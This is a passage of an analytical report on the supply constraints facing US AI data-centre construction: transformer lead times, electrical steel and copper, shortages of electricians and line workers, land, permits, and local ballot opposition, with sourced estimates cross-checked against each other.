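Transformer deliveries rise by half between the first year and the third, yet the wait grows from 12 months to 20. The 20-month wait would therefore coincide with record deliveries. In the fourth year, orders fall, deliveries rise again, and the wait drops quickly.

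Some of the backlog may also be orders for transformers that customers don't need. If 70 of the 250 transformers in the third year's backlog are duplicates, or are for projects that will never be built, the wait for the remaining 180 is about 14 months. Long waits encourage such orders. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* describes developers having to order further and further ahead, which fills the factories' schedules and lengthens the wait for everyone else. Developers now order power equipment years before a project has a customer, according to Global Data Center Hub.

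This has already happened with pole-mounted transformers. Wood Mackenzie reported that US utilities stockpiled them in 2022 and 2023, then needed fewer new ones, and wait times fell.

Backlogs measured in dollars also overstate how much the queue has grown, because prices have risen. Hitachi Energy's order backlog more than tripled in four years to over $30 billion, according to the IEA, but power transformer prices rose by around 75% between 2019 and 2024. If Hitachi's prices rose as much, a tripled backlog would represent only about 1.7 times as much equipment.

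The shortage is still real. Prices wouldn't have risen so far if manufacturers had spare capacity, and Wood Mackenzie found that suppliers' profit margins on power transformers had quadrupled. But long lead times alone aren't enough to predict how many data centres will go without power.

### Why manufacturers expand slowly

A large transformer has a core of stacked steel sheets with copper wire wound around it. Much of the winding is skilled handwork. Workers dry the insulation in an oven, because moisture weakens it, and then test the finished unit at high voltage. The drying ovens and test laboratories are specialised and expensive, so a company can't double its output just by renting another building.

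Each utility also orders equipment to its own specifications, according to *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity* (Gordon, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Factories therefore have to repeat engineering work that they could do once if utilities shared a design.

The IEA reports that manufacturers remember past slumps, when orders were few and returns poor, and that some are unsure how long present demand will last. Their caution is reasonable, because a plant that opens in 2029 will need customers through the 2030s, and today's orders may include duplicates. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the IEA's 2026 study, manufacturers will probably expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones.

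Even so, they have announced a good deal of new capacity in North America. The details below come from POWER, except those about the Mississippi plant, which come from *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026).

| Manufacturer and site | Investment | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| HD Hyundai Electric, Alabama | not given | 30% more US production by 2026 |
| Siemens Energy, North Carolina | $150 million | First large transformers in early 2027 |
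| Eaton, South Carolina | $340 million | Three-phase transformers from 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, Virginia | $457 million | Largest US plant for large transformers by 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Mississippi | $528 million | Transformers of 10 to 160 MVA from 2029 |
| Virginia Transformer, Georgia | $40 million | 70% more output, no date given |

The Mississippi plant will make transformers in the sizes a data-centre substation is likely to use, but it will open too late to help before the last year or two of the decade. Expansions of existing plants can help sooner. Rystad Energy expected nearly 200,000 MVA of new manufacturing capacity worldwide in 2026, with the US adding the most. If a 1 GW data centre needs 2,000 MVA at each of two voltage steps, including generous spares, this extra capacity could equip about 50 GW of data centres a year. Power plants, utilities and other factories will take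 much of the output, and new production lines seldom reach full output in their first year.

Wood Mackenzie forecast in September 2025 how far US supply would fall short of demand:

| Type of transformer | Shortage in 2025 | Shortage in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 7,373 units | 1,106 units |
| Step-up transformers for power plants | 736 units | 140 units |
| Three-phase pad-mounted | 27,546 units | 43,731 units |
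| Pole-mounted | 43,858 units | surplus of 7,915 units |

The shortage of large transformers narrows because factories expand and the loss of tax credits reduces the number of new solar and wind farms. The shortage of three-phase pad-mounted units, which data centres buy by the hundred, grows. But 20 GW of new data centres a year would need only about 6,700 of these units, or about 3% of the roughly 210,000 a year that the 2025 figures imply US buyers could get. Data-centre units are much bigger than average, so they would take up more than 3% of factory time.

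A newer forecast is more pessimistic about large transformers. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports on a Johns Hopkins University study by Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao. If electricity demand stays high, they expect the US to be almost 15% short of transformers and 30% short of other critical grid equipment by 2030. A trade disruption that cut off up to 70% of materials from unstable trading partners would widen the gaps to about 25% and 36%. If demand grows modestly, they expect enough transformers but still a shortage of about 16% in other equipment.

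The shortage of 1,106 power transformers that Wood Mackenzie forecasts would be only about 4% of demand if demand stays near its 2025 level. The Johns Hopkins forecast has the advantage of being made after another year of rising data-centre forecasts. But both forecasts depend heavily on demand, and Dvorkin and Yao attribute up to two thirds of the shortfall to data centres. If developers finish fewer projects than planned, much of the shortage should disappear.

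### Electrical steel

Transformer cores use grain-oriented electrical steel. Mills roll and heat it so that its crystals line up, which lets it magnetise easily in one direction and waste less energy as heat. The steel accounts for more than 20% of the cost of a large transformer, according to the IEA. Its price doubled between 2021 and mid-2023, partly because some mills switched to making a different electrical steel for electric car motors.

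China makes about a third of the world's supply. The only US producer is the Cleveland-Cliffs mill in Butler, Pennsylvania. In October 2026, Cleveland-Cliffs and the federal government promoted a $200 million investment in the mill, $75 million of it federal (Glover, 2026, *Feds, Cleveland-Cliffs tout $200M investment in Butler Works*). The investment should help the mill, but a fire or strike there would still stop all US production. Gordon recommends bringing in a second supplier.

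US transformer makers depend on foreign steel more than steel import figures suggest. Since the 2018 tariffs, they have increasingly bought finished cores from Mexico and Canada, because cores that meet the terms of the North American trade agreement are exempt from the duty. Wood Mackenzie priced a 20 MVA transformer built in the US at $1.28 million before tariffs. After tariffs, the price was $1.41 million with imported electrical steel and $1.36 million with an imported core. The steel tariff therefore encourages manufacturers to move the cutting and stacking of cores abroad.

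The main substitute for grain-oriented steel is amorphous metal, an alloy cooled too fast to form crystals. It wastes less energy and suits small distribution transformers, but large power transformers still need grain-oriented steel. A 2024 federal efficiency rule favoured amorphous metal for some distribution transformers. By August 2026 the Energy Department was reconsidering the rule, according to *Cliffs CEO says grain-oriented steel essential* (McCormick, 2026). Weakening it would protect demand for the Butler mill's steel, but would also keep more small transformers using the grain-oriented steel that large ones need.

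### Structural steel and copper

Ordinary steel for frames, reinforcement and racks is far more plentiful. The eight buildings at Stargate Abilene have about 4 million square feet of floor space for 1.2 GW. At 25 pounds of frame steel per square foot, a generous allowance for low buildings, their frames would contain about 45,000 tonnes, or 38,000 tonnes per gigawatt. Reinforcing bars, racks, pipes and equipment supports might bring the total to 100,000 tonnes per gigawatt. Building 20 GW a year would then take 2 million tonnes, about 2.5% of the roughly 80 million tonnes US mills produce each year.

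Even if the estimate is too low by half, data centres couldn't exhaust the country's steel. The price of steel is also unlikely to stop their construction. If steel costs $1,500 a tonne and the 50% tariff in force since June 2025 raises that by half, building a 1 GW campus costs an extra $75 million, less than 0.2% of the total.

Delays are more likely in fabrication, when workers cut, drill and weld standard beams into the parts of a particular building. Mills normally deliver standard beams within weeks or a few months, but a fabricator also needs finished drawings and free space in the shop. During the warehouse boom of 2021 and 2022, some builders waited most of a year for roof joists and decking. A similar rush could delay data centres by months, but builders can change the design or use concrete instead.

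This makes it hard to accept the Johns Hopkins study's finding, as Tuddenham reports it, that steel and nickel "will be nearly impossible to source by 2030". That could be true of particular grades for grid equipment, but not of steel in general unless demand from every other industry also rises enormously.

Dvorkin and Yao expect copper to run short first, as early as 2027. At the commonly quoted figure of 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, 20 GW of data centres would need 540,000 tonnes. That is about 2% of the world's annual production of refined copper, but close to a third of what the US uses in a year. Data centres can therefore affect the American copper market much more than the steel market.

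The form of copper matters, as it does with steel. Copper trades worldwide, but transformer makers told Wood Mackenzie that copper winding wire of the right specification was a bottleneck. The US imposed a 50% tariff on many copper products in August 2025. Builders can replace some copper with aluminium, and the IEA says cable makers are increasingly using aluminium in underground and subsea cables as well as overhead lines.

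### How buyers get round the wait

Large customers increasingly reserve factory capacity before they know exactly what they will order. European utilities sign framework agreements that typically last up to five years, according to the IEA. Sweden's grid operator has an eight-year agreement with Hitachi Energy for deliveries from 2027 to 2032. Most American buyers still order for one project at a time. Long agreements give manufacturers a reason to expand, but without that expansion, reservations only change which customers get transformers first.

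AI companies are well placed to outbid utilities for large transformers. At Wood Mackenzie's price of $1.28 million per 20 MVA, 2,000 MVA would cost about $130 million, or 0.3% of the cost of a 1 GW data centre. Paying double would add another 0.3%. A small utility has to recover the same premium from its customers, and *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) cites Dvorkin as saying that it ends up on electricity bills. Outbidding a utility can also hurt a data centre, because the utility may need those transformers to strengthen the grid that supplies the data centre.

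Standard transformer designs could raise output without a new factory. Industrial buyers already use more standardised equipment than grid operators do, and a developer building eight identical data halls can order the same transformer for all of them. If utilities agreed on common designs, they could also share spares. Gordon thinks a useful government stockpile would be very difficult to build while most large transformers are custom-made.

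Refurbishing an old transformer can avoid the need for a new core, and owners can recycle the metal from units that are beyond repair. Both depend on what is available in the right size. The Johns Hopkins researchers also recommend cheap sensors that track the load on a transformer, so that utilities can use more of the capacity they already have.

Imports already provide most of the transformers that Americans buy, mainly from Mexico, Europe and South Korea. China accounted for a quarter of the world's trade in power transformers in 2023, but US rules make its products hard to use. Projects that claim certain energy tax credits face limits on Chinese equipment. Tariffs on steel and aluminium have also applied to the metal in finished transformers since August 2025:

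tariff rate = 50% × share of the value that is steel or aluminium

If those metals make up 40% of a transformer's value, the rate is 20%, and the rest of the value is still subject to the ordinary tariff for the transformer's country of origin. The government also restricts some foreign grid equipment for security reasons. Gordon argues that the government should treat parts capable of remote communication differently from steel cores and copper windings, which can't communicate.

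Prefabricated modules save time during installation. A factory can assemble a transformer, switchgear and backup batteries in one enclosure, test them together and ship the unit to the site, where electricians then have far fewer connections to make. The module maker still has to wait for transformers and breakers, as other buyers do.

Some data centres may eventually need fewer conventional transformers. The IEA reports that AI data centres are shifting towards distributing high-voltage direct current internally, which solid-state transformers could supply using semiconductors and a much smaller core. Gordon recommends loans, grants and demonstration funding for solid-state transformers, which suggests that they aren't ready to replace conventional ones in large numbers. They would also increase demand for power electronics, whose critical materials come from a few producers, notably in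 China.

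## Electricians, line workers and the time it takes to train them

Even a transformer that arrives on time can't be used until a crew has installed, connected and tested it. McConathy and Tofsky estimate a need for about 760,000 additional power and grid workers by 2030, about a third of them for Europe. The figure is easy to mistake for an American total because they give it straight after a figure for new US power plants, and Lichtenberg repeated it in an article about American labour shortages.

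### Where the 760,000 comes from

The estimate comes from an article that Goldman Sachs published in July 2025, based on work by its research division.

| Type of work | Extra workers by 2030 |
|---|---|
| US transmission and interconnection | 207,000 |
| US manufacturing, construction and operation of power technologies | 300,000 |
| US total, as Goldman rounds it | 510,000 |
| European Union | 250,000 |
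| Both | 760,000 |

Data centres account for perhaps 120,000 to 200,000 of the 510,000 American jobs, which would serve growth in electricity use of every kind. The higher figure is based on growth in demand. Goldman expected US power demand to grow by 2.5% a year from 2023 to 2030, with data centres contributing 1 percentage point of that, and two fifths of the jobs is about 204,000. The lower figure is based on generating capacity. The jobs estimate assumes 300 GW of new US capacity, and Goldman expected data centres to need 72 GW, or 24% of that, which would take about 122,000 workers.

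Data centres' share has probably grown, because Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of data-centre demand in *GS SUSTAIN* (2026). The total could still turn out lower if the US built more gas plants and fewer solar and wind farms, because Goldman estimates that renewable power takes more than 2.5 times as much labour as fossil fuels over a plant's life. In a newer report, Goldman estimates that the US will need about 500,000 more workers, according to Burleigh's *Goldman Sachs says America's energy sector will need 500,000 more workers*, published in August 2026.

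Goldman counted only jobs in supplying power, so the totals leave out the electricians and pipefitters who build the data centres. Of the jobs it counted, the bank considers the 207,000 in transmission and interconnection harder to fill than those in power plant construction, which takes relatively little training and is easier to automate.

### 45,000 apprentices are not 45,000 new workers a year

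According to Goldman, the US had 45,000 active energy apprenticeships in 2024 and needs 65,000 a year. The second number follows from the need for workers in transmission and distribution:

(207,000 new jobs + 179,000 retirements) ÷ 6 years = about 64,000 workers a year

The figure of 65,000 apprentices a year already includes replacements for retiring workers, since the new jobs alone would take 34,500 workers a year. Power Magazine's *Bridging the Gap* incorrectly describes the 65,000 as enough only for the new jobs.

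The 65,000 is the number of new workers needed each year, while the 45,000 is the number of "active" apprenticeships, which normally means everyone in training at a given time. Burleigh calls the 45,000 "entrants", which would make the two figures comparable, but Goldman's wording doesn't support that. If training takes four years and nobody drops out, 45,000 apprentices produce about 11,000 qualified workers a year.

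Many apprentices drop out. Construction programmes had about 290,000 apprentices in the 2024 fiscal year, and fewer than 40,000 finished, according to Contractor Supply Magazine's *ABC Says Apprenticeships Programs Are Not Meeting Workforce Needs* (2025). For 2025, Independent Electrical Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists* estimates 313,000 to 336,000 apprentices and 38,000 to 43,000 completions. In both years, completions equalled about 12% to 14% of the number in training. At that rate, 45,000 energy apprentices would produce about 6,000 qualified workers a year, or 36,000 in six years. Producing 65,000 a year would take around 500,000 apprentices, far more than the whole construction industry has.

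Even the figure of 45,000 may be too high. Goldman attributes it to the Department of Labor, but the department counted only 25,473 energy apprentices in 2024 (U.S. Department of Labor, 2025). Goldman may have included more occupations. The department's count rose to 29,081 in 2025, 54% more than in 2021 (U.S. Department of Labor, *Energy*, 2026).

Fewer than nine tenths of the jobs may stay empty, because apprentices do useful work while they learn, some companies train people outside the registered system, and many grid jobs, such as engineering and planning, don't require an apprenticeship. The US has just over 100,000 electrical line workers, according to *Workforce*, a fact sheet from the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities. If most of Goldman's 207,000 new workers were line workers, the number of line workers would have to at least double in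 six years.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects 10,700 openings a year for line workers between 2024 and 2034, according to Rochas in *Data Center Rush Worsens Shortages of Power, Grid Workers*. That is about a sixth of Goldman's 65,000. The BLS forecast may be too low, since it extends economy-wide trends and may not fully reflect the data-centre boom. Even if the true number is twice as high, though, the shortage of line workers is much smaller than a comparison with 386,000 suggests.

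BLS projects 81,000 openings a year for electricians, most of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. It expects the number of electricians, about 800,000 today, to grow by 9% over the decade, or around 7,000 additional jobs a year. Independent Electrical Contractors, a trade association, describes the openings as a need for 80,000 "net new" electricians a year, which counts replacements as growth.

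### Labour per megawatt

A second method starts from the amount of construction instead of investment in the power industry. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* assumes 5 person-years of work per megawatt of new data centre, 6 per megawatt of new power plant and 0.05 per megawatt of transmission.

The table applies these rates to a 1 GW data centre with 1 GW of new power plants, then to 50 GW of each over five years.

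| Work | 1 GW | 50 GW over five years, average workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | 5,000 person-years | 50,000 people |
| Building power plants | 6,000 person-years | 60,000 people |
| Building transmission | 50 person-years | 500 people |
| Total | 11,050 person-years | 110,500 people |

The busiest year would take more people than the average. If builders completed 6 GW in the first year and 14 GW in the last, the last year would take about 155,000 people. If US data-centre capacity grew by 63 GW from 2025 to 2030, as Goldman expected, the average would be about 139,000.

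CSIS used these rates in three scenarios for the extra skilled workers needed by 2030, beyond the growth BLS already expects.

| Scenario | What happens to investment in AI | Extra skilled workers |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-com boom | Peaks in 2025, then falls back | about 63,000 |
| Personal computer | Surges until 2028, then levels off | over 100,000 |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Continues at today's pace through 2030 and beyond | about 140,000 |

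Investment didn't peak in 2025, so the lowest scenario is already out of date.

The rate of 5 person-years per megawatt for data centres is plausible. At that rate, Stargate Abilene's 1.2 GW would take 6,000 person-years, or an average of 2,400 people over two and a half years. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* gives a much higher figure, about 1,500 skilled tradespeople for a data centre of 250,000 square feet. At that ratio, Abilene's 4 million square feet would take 24,000. PwC doesn't say how long each person stays, so it may be counting everyone who works on the site at some point.

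CSIS estimates that a data center needs about 1,800 hours of electrical work per megawatt, compared with 200 to 400 for a traditional office building. At that rate, a 1 GW site would take 1.8 million hours, or about 900 person-years, and building 10 GW a year would occupy around 9,000 electricians, roughly 1% of those in the country. The real number is probably higher, because CSIS based its mix of trades on federal data for general contractors, who usually hire specialist electrical firms to do the wiring. Three times as many electricians would still be about 3% of the national total, so a shortage is much more likely around a few large campuses than across the country.

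CSIS's transmission rate of 50 person-years per gigawatt looks far too low, because 50 people could hardly build a long high-voltage line and its substations in a year. At that rate, the 300 GW of new power plants in Goldman's estimate would require 15,000 person-years of transmission work, or an average of 2,500 people over six years. Goldman's figure is 207,000, more than 80 times as many. It probably includes permanent jobs and work on local distribution lines, but those can't easily explain such a large difference. The two estimates differ most for the jobs that Goldman considers hardest to fill.

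CSIS's high scenario may be too low for another reason. Its model first predicted 80 GW of new power plants by 2030, but CSIS cut this to 50 GW because AI chips are busy only about 60% of the time. It reasoned that idle chips make computing more expensive and so slow investment. But electricians have to wire a data centre for its full load however busy the chips are. Building 80 GW over five years would take an average of about 177,000 people at the same rates.

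### Why line work takes three or four years to learn

Line apprentices learn to climb poles and towers, lift heavy equipment, join and tension cables, and make a disconnected line safe to touch. Later they learn to work on live lines carrying thousands of volts, where a mistake can kill. They learn most of this beside a qualified worker, so a utility can't take on more apprentices than its experienced crews can supervise. Goldman estimates that training for skilled transmission and distribution jobs takes three to four years.

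Electricians train for four or five years, with about 2,000 hours on the job each year. Under licensing rules, only those who have finished training can work on live equipment. CSIS gives a similar training period for pipefitters and cooling technicians, who weld and connect the pipes that carry coolant to the chips. Workers in these trades are the hardest to replace at a data centre. A contractor can train a labourer much faster, but extra labourers can't do the final connections and tests.

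Training more people also takes more instructors. CSIS reports that an electrician with data-centre experience may earn $80,000 to $120,000 a year in the field, while instructors often earn $50,000 to $70,000. A training centre with modern electrical or cooling equipment can cost $5 million to $10 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of a data centre, so a technology company could pay for both the building and higher salaries for instructors. But taking electricians off construction sites to teach would make the shortage slightly worse at first.

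Retirements add to the demand for training. The IEA's *World Energy Employment 2025* finds that worldwide there are 1.4 grid workers within ten years of retirement for every one under 25, compared with 1.2 in the economy as a whole. In advanced economies, the ratio across the whole energy sector is 2.4. The IEA expects two out of three energy workers hired between now and 2035 to replace retirees.

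A ratio above 1 suggests that employers have to recruit many people just to keep their workforce the same size. It doesn't mean that the workforce is shrinking, because many people join after they turn 25. Some of the more alarming statistics are harder to believe. Rochas cites a projection that 41% of American construction workers will retire by 2031, but according to CSIS only a fifth to a quarter are 55 or older. PwC gives the average age of a line worker as 52, while Goldman cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of utility workers had less than ten years' experience. Those two findings are hard to reconcile, though line workers may be older than other utility workers.

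### How severe the shortage is

In a 2025 federal report, 59% of utilities said they had trouble hiring line workers. Among companies building transmission, distribution and storage, 89% had at least some difficulty finding qualified workers, according to Power Magazine. But "at least some difficulty" could mean anything from a job that took an extra month to fill to a vacancy that stopped a project. The IEA's survey is a little more informative. Half of the grid companies had changed their hiring requirements because of shortages, and over 40% faced high or very high competition for skilled workers.

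In a January survey by the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), 28% of contractors expected hiring to become harder in 2026 and another 26% expected it to remain difficult. About 35% expected no change and 12% expected it to become easier.

Job vacancies show that the construction labor market is tight, though most jobs are filled. American construction had 251,000 open jobs at the end of August 2026, up from 213,000 a year earlier, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026). About 2.9% of construction jobs were vacant. Contractors also laid off only 99,000 people in August, nearly 46% fewer than a year earlier, according to *Construction layoffs hit lowest level since 2000* (Phillips, 2026). Independent Electrical Contractors estimates that the construction industry is short nearly 350,000 workers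 in 2026, which is more than the number of open construction jobs in August.

Pay has risen moderately. Rochas reports that average hourly earnings for construction workers below management rose 4.8% in a year, to $38.73 in April 2026. Pay may have risen much faster near data centres than this national average. Anirban Basu, chief economist of the contractors' association ABC, told Rochas that many urgent data-centre projects pay electricians significantly more. Demand is particularly high in Virginia, the Carolinas and Georgia, where data-centre and power construction are both growing.

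It is harder to show how much delay the shortage causes. Goldman cites a 2024 AGC survey in which worker shortages were the largest source of project delays, but the survey covered construction in general. Contractors also have a reason to blame a labour shortage rather than their own planning when a project runs late. PwC says that getting a qualified crew on site takes six months in some regions. That wait would matter much more to a data centre with an 18-month schedule than to a transmission line that takes five years.

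Recent hiring is the best evidence that the supply of workers can respond to demand. In December 2026, Goldman economists estimated that construction employment exposed to data centres had grown by 319,000 jobs more than its normal trend since 2022 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Their June estimate was 212,000. Contractors therefore added about 107,000 jobs above trend in six months, while hiring across the US economy was stalling.

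The 319,000 must include many people doing other work for similar contractors, and perhaps some building factories. At 5 person-years per megawatt, that many workers could build 64 GW of data centres a year, about five times the yearly average in Goldman's own forecast. The figure also isn't directly comparable with CSIS's 140,000, which covers only skilled trades and includes power plants. But the 319,000 is hard to reconcile with the view that construction companies can't find people.

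Some of the new workers have probably come from house building, which has been weak. This gives data centres electricians and labourers quickly, without training them from scratch, but the flow could reverse if house building recovers. It also helps the grid much less, because an electrician who wires houses can't work on live transmission lines without further training.

### What can help before 2030

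Higher pay works fastest for data centres. At $38.73 an hour, a person-year costs about $77,000 in wages, or perhaps $155,000 with benefits, overtime and the contractor's other costs. The 5,000 person-years for a 1 GW campus would then cost about $775 million, less than 2% of the $40 billion to $50 billion total. Doubling everyone's pay on the site would cost about two weeks' revenue at the rental price of H100 chips.

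Much of this money moves workers from one employer to another. Power Magazine describes a small engineering firm that takes six to nine months to fill each position and lost a junior engineer to a competitor within months of training them. Utilities also struggle to hire and keep workers, so a technology company that outbids its utility for them may then wait longer for a grid connection, as with transformers. Over several years, higher pay should also bring more people into the trades and lead some older workers to postpone retirement.

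Travelling crews can help immediately, because the shortage varies widely by region. PwC recommends good temporary housing, travel allowances and schedules that let workers go home regularly. Aerotek, a staffing company, has recruited more than 1,000 solar workers for eight projects in Texas and tries to move them to new sites as each one finishes. Electricians can find it harder to work in another state when states don't recognise each other's licences. CSIS recommends that states agree to recognise them, which would cost little and could take effect well before 2030.

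PwC considers prefabrication the most useful measure in the near term. Moving a third of the electrical work on a 1 GW site to a factory would remove 600,000 hours of work from the site, equivalent to 300 electricians for a year. Factory workers can also specialise in a few repeated tasks, which takes less training than learning the whole trade, but the developer has to settle the design earlier.

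Retraining can help within a year or two. The IEA estimates that about two thirds of workers in oil and gas supply have the basic skills to move into other energy jobs, and several large oil companies announced job cuts in 2025. A refinery pipefitter already knows most of what is needed to work on a cooling system. People without related experience can qualify for particular tasks before completing an apprenticeship. Training them for those tasks is probably a better use of the next three years than expecting every newcomer to become a fully qualified electrician.

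Larger apprenticeship programmes have little time left to add qualified workers by 2030. A line worker who starts training at the beginning of 2027 will finish in 2030 or early 2031, and an electrician who starts a five-year programme at the same time will finish in 2032. CSIS says that in its high scenario, the US would have to expand apprenticeships by at least half by 2030. France has expanded training fairly quickly. Its Grid School programme grew from 45 vocational schools to more than 200 after 2023 and now prepares over 2,000 students a year for jobs on the grid. An American programme of the same size relative to population would train about 10,000 students a year, close to the 10,700 annual openings BLS projects for line workers.

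Immigration could bring in qualified people sooner. CSIS argues that the US will need immigration while domestic training expands, along with short courses to help foreign tradespeople obtain American licences. But US policy has become more restrictive. NAHB reports that immigration enforcement has left some construction sites with fewer workers, partly because people have stopped coming to work. A policy change in 2027 could still help before 2030, but there is little sign of one.

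Robots will probably make less difference by then. Goldman expects the market for humanoid robots to grow from 20,000 units in 2025 to 1.4 million in 2035, with widespread commercial use beginning between 2027 and 2029. China's State Grid is spending about $1 billion on 8,500 robots to inspect and maintain its network. Inspection is much easier to automate than pulling cable through an unfinished building, where the layout changes every day. Builders already use robots for surveying, tying reinforcing bars and repetitive welding. This saves some labour, but not much of it is work that takes years to learn.

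AI software could help with desk work sooner than with manual work. The IEA classes 35% of grid jobs as high-skilled, including those of power-system engineers and planners, compared with 22% in the whole economy. Agents that draft designs, check drawings or prepare connection studies would let each engineer handle more projects. The IEA found in 2025 that AI did little to ease shortages in manual trades, and even much better software can't do the physical work.

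## Land, permits and local opposition

McConathy and Tofsky list limited land for large projects as one of the bottlenecks. The size of the campuses developers are already building gives a rough idea of how much land AI will take.

### How much land a gigawatt takes

| Campus | Area | Planned capacity | Acres per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 875 acres | 1.2 GW | 730 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | about 1,200 acres | 2.2 GW | 550 |
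| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 3,650 acres | up to 5 GW | 730 |

The figure for Hyperion's area comes from Consumer Reports, and Meta said in 2025 that the campus could eventually reach 5 GW. If Meta stopped at 2 GW, the campus would take about 1,800 acres per gigawatt.

Goldman expected US data centres to add 63 GW between 2025 and 2030. At 730 acres per gigawatt, the new sites would cover about 46,000 acres, or 72 square miles. This is slightly more than the area of Washington, D.C., and about 0.002% of the land in the lower 48 states.

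Even under much higher forecasts, bare land would not be scarce unless every campus had to run on its own solar farm. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, added up the capacity of 5,105 existing and announced campuses, which they had to estimate for about half the sites. If developers built everything they had announced by March 2026, the country would have 430 GW of data centres at the end of 2030, a figure the researchers treat as an outer bound. Those data centres would fit on about 490 square miles, less than 0.02% of the lower 48 states. Giving each campus its own solar farm would take about 40 times that area.

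### What makes a site usable

A large data-centre campus needs several hundred acres in one piece, high-capacity power lines, fibre-optic cable, a way to cool the chips, suitable zoning and a local government willing to approve it. Few sites have all of these, though many have some.

The grid can't deliver enough power for large data centers to much of the emptiest land. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, simulated the same new load at six locations on the Texas grid from May to October, with nothing new built. A constant 5 GW load uses about 22 TWh over those months. The grid fell short by at most 0.14 TWh around Houston, Austin and southern Dallas–Fort Worth, but by 5.6 TWh at Abilene and 18.7 TWh at Childress, a small town in the Texas Panhandle, where it could supply only about 15% of the new demand.

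A remote site can still work. In the model, either new transmission lines or gas plants at the data centres made it possible to serve 5 GW at all six locations. But a new line could take years to build, and a gas plant needs turbines, a pipeline and an air permit.

Fibre is a much smaller obstacle. If laying cable costs $100,000 a mile, connecting a site 100 miles away costs $10 million, a trivial sum for a $40 billion campus.

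Water supply can determine where a data centre is built or how it is cooled. Evaporative cooling is cheap but uses up local water. In February 2024, a Chilean environmental court partly annulled the approval of Google's planned data centre at Cerrillos, as Marciniak describes. The court wanted the assessment to include the effect of climate change on the aquifer under Santiago. Google withdrew the design and said a new one would use air cooling. Companies can usually switch to air cooling elsewhere too, but it uses more electricity in hot weather.

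Local governments decide which uses they allow on each piece of land, and large, flat sites near power lines are often farmland. To build a data centre on farmland, a developer has to ask for a new zoning category or a special permit, usually at a public hearing where neighbours can speak. The council can refuse, or set conditions on noise, building height and distance from homes.

The developer may also have to buy from many owners. If a site has ten owners and each has a 90% chance of selling, the chance that all ten sell is 35%. A buyer can sometimes redraw the boundary around an owner who refuses, but not if that owner's field lies between the site and the substation.

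These requirements conflict because the strongest parts of the grid tend to be near cities, where more people live close enough to object, while the places with the fewest neighbours often have the weakest lines. Goldman is therefore right that suitable land is limited, but a developer can make more land suitable by getting a power line and a permit.

### Whether agents have to run near people

McConathy and Tofsky also argue that more inference makes latency (the delay before a response arrives) critical, "pushing compute closer to where people live and work". Their argument is hard to reconcile with how agents spend their time.

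Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes 30 milliseconds to go 3,000 kilometres and back, or perhaps 60 with detours and network equipment. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the LATS agent averaged 71 model calls per request and took about five minutes on the larger model. Even if every call made that trip, the distance would add only about four seconds, or 1.4%. If the agent's software ran in the same building as the model, it would add a fraction of a second, less than the 1.2 seconds taken by a single Wikipedia lookup.

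Keeping delays short matters more for live speech and for robots that must react to their surroundings. Some customers must also keep data in a particular country. But an agent that spends an hour fixing software can run almost anywhere with a good connection.

Developers don't seem to be moving towards cities. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found that data centres planned for 2026 to 2030 are in census tracts (small statistical areas) about five times less densely populated than tracts without data centres. Two thirds of new data centres will go to rural places, according to a Pew Research Center figure in The Daily Yonder's *The Yonder Report* (2026). A sparsely populated tract can still be close to a city, so these figures don't prove that distance from cities is irrelevant. According to the American Public Power Association, Goldman's research division names power availability and "time-to-client"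 as the main factors in location. The latter most likely means how soon a customer can start using the site.

Goldman's advice to invest in urban data centres could still be sound. A building that already has a grid connection in a crowded region is valuable regardless of how close it is to its users, because competitors can't easily get a connection there.

### Votes, polls and refused projects

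On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to the CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

Ohio had 21 of the data centre measures. In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) lists five Ohio communities that banned data centres outright and four that banned those using more than 25 megawatts, a limit that excludes any large AI campus. Illinois had seven measures, some for a moratorium, which is a temporary stop on approvals. One Wisconsin community now requires a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million.

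Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which tracks these votes, includes zoning referendums and agreements with individual developers as well as bans. Some of the measures were only advisory. The results aren't a fair sample of the country, since a measure usually reaches the ballot only where a project or an organised campaign already exists. The votes directly affected about 0.1% of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the US.

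In a summer 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of adults and 70% of those under 30 opposed new data centres in their area, Arshad reports. In Ohio, 71% favoured a temporary ban on construction, according to an October poll by Bowling Green State University. In another survey, rural residents worried more than others about electricity costs and the loss of farmland (Cross, 2026, *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns*). These concerns are a problem for developers who choose rural sites partly to avoid opposition.

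The amount of capacity that opponents have stopped is harder to estimate. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 delayed or cancelled projects and valued them at over $130 billion. If that value includes computing equipment, at a total of $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, the projects represent about 3 GW. If it covers only buildings and power systems, at around $12 billion per gigawatt, they represent closer to 11 GW. Both estimates combine abandoned projects with those that opened late or moved elsewhere.

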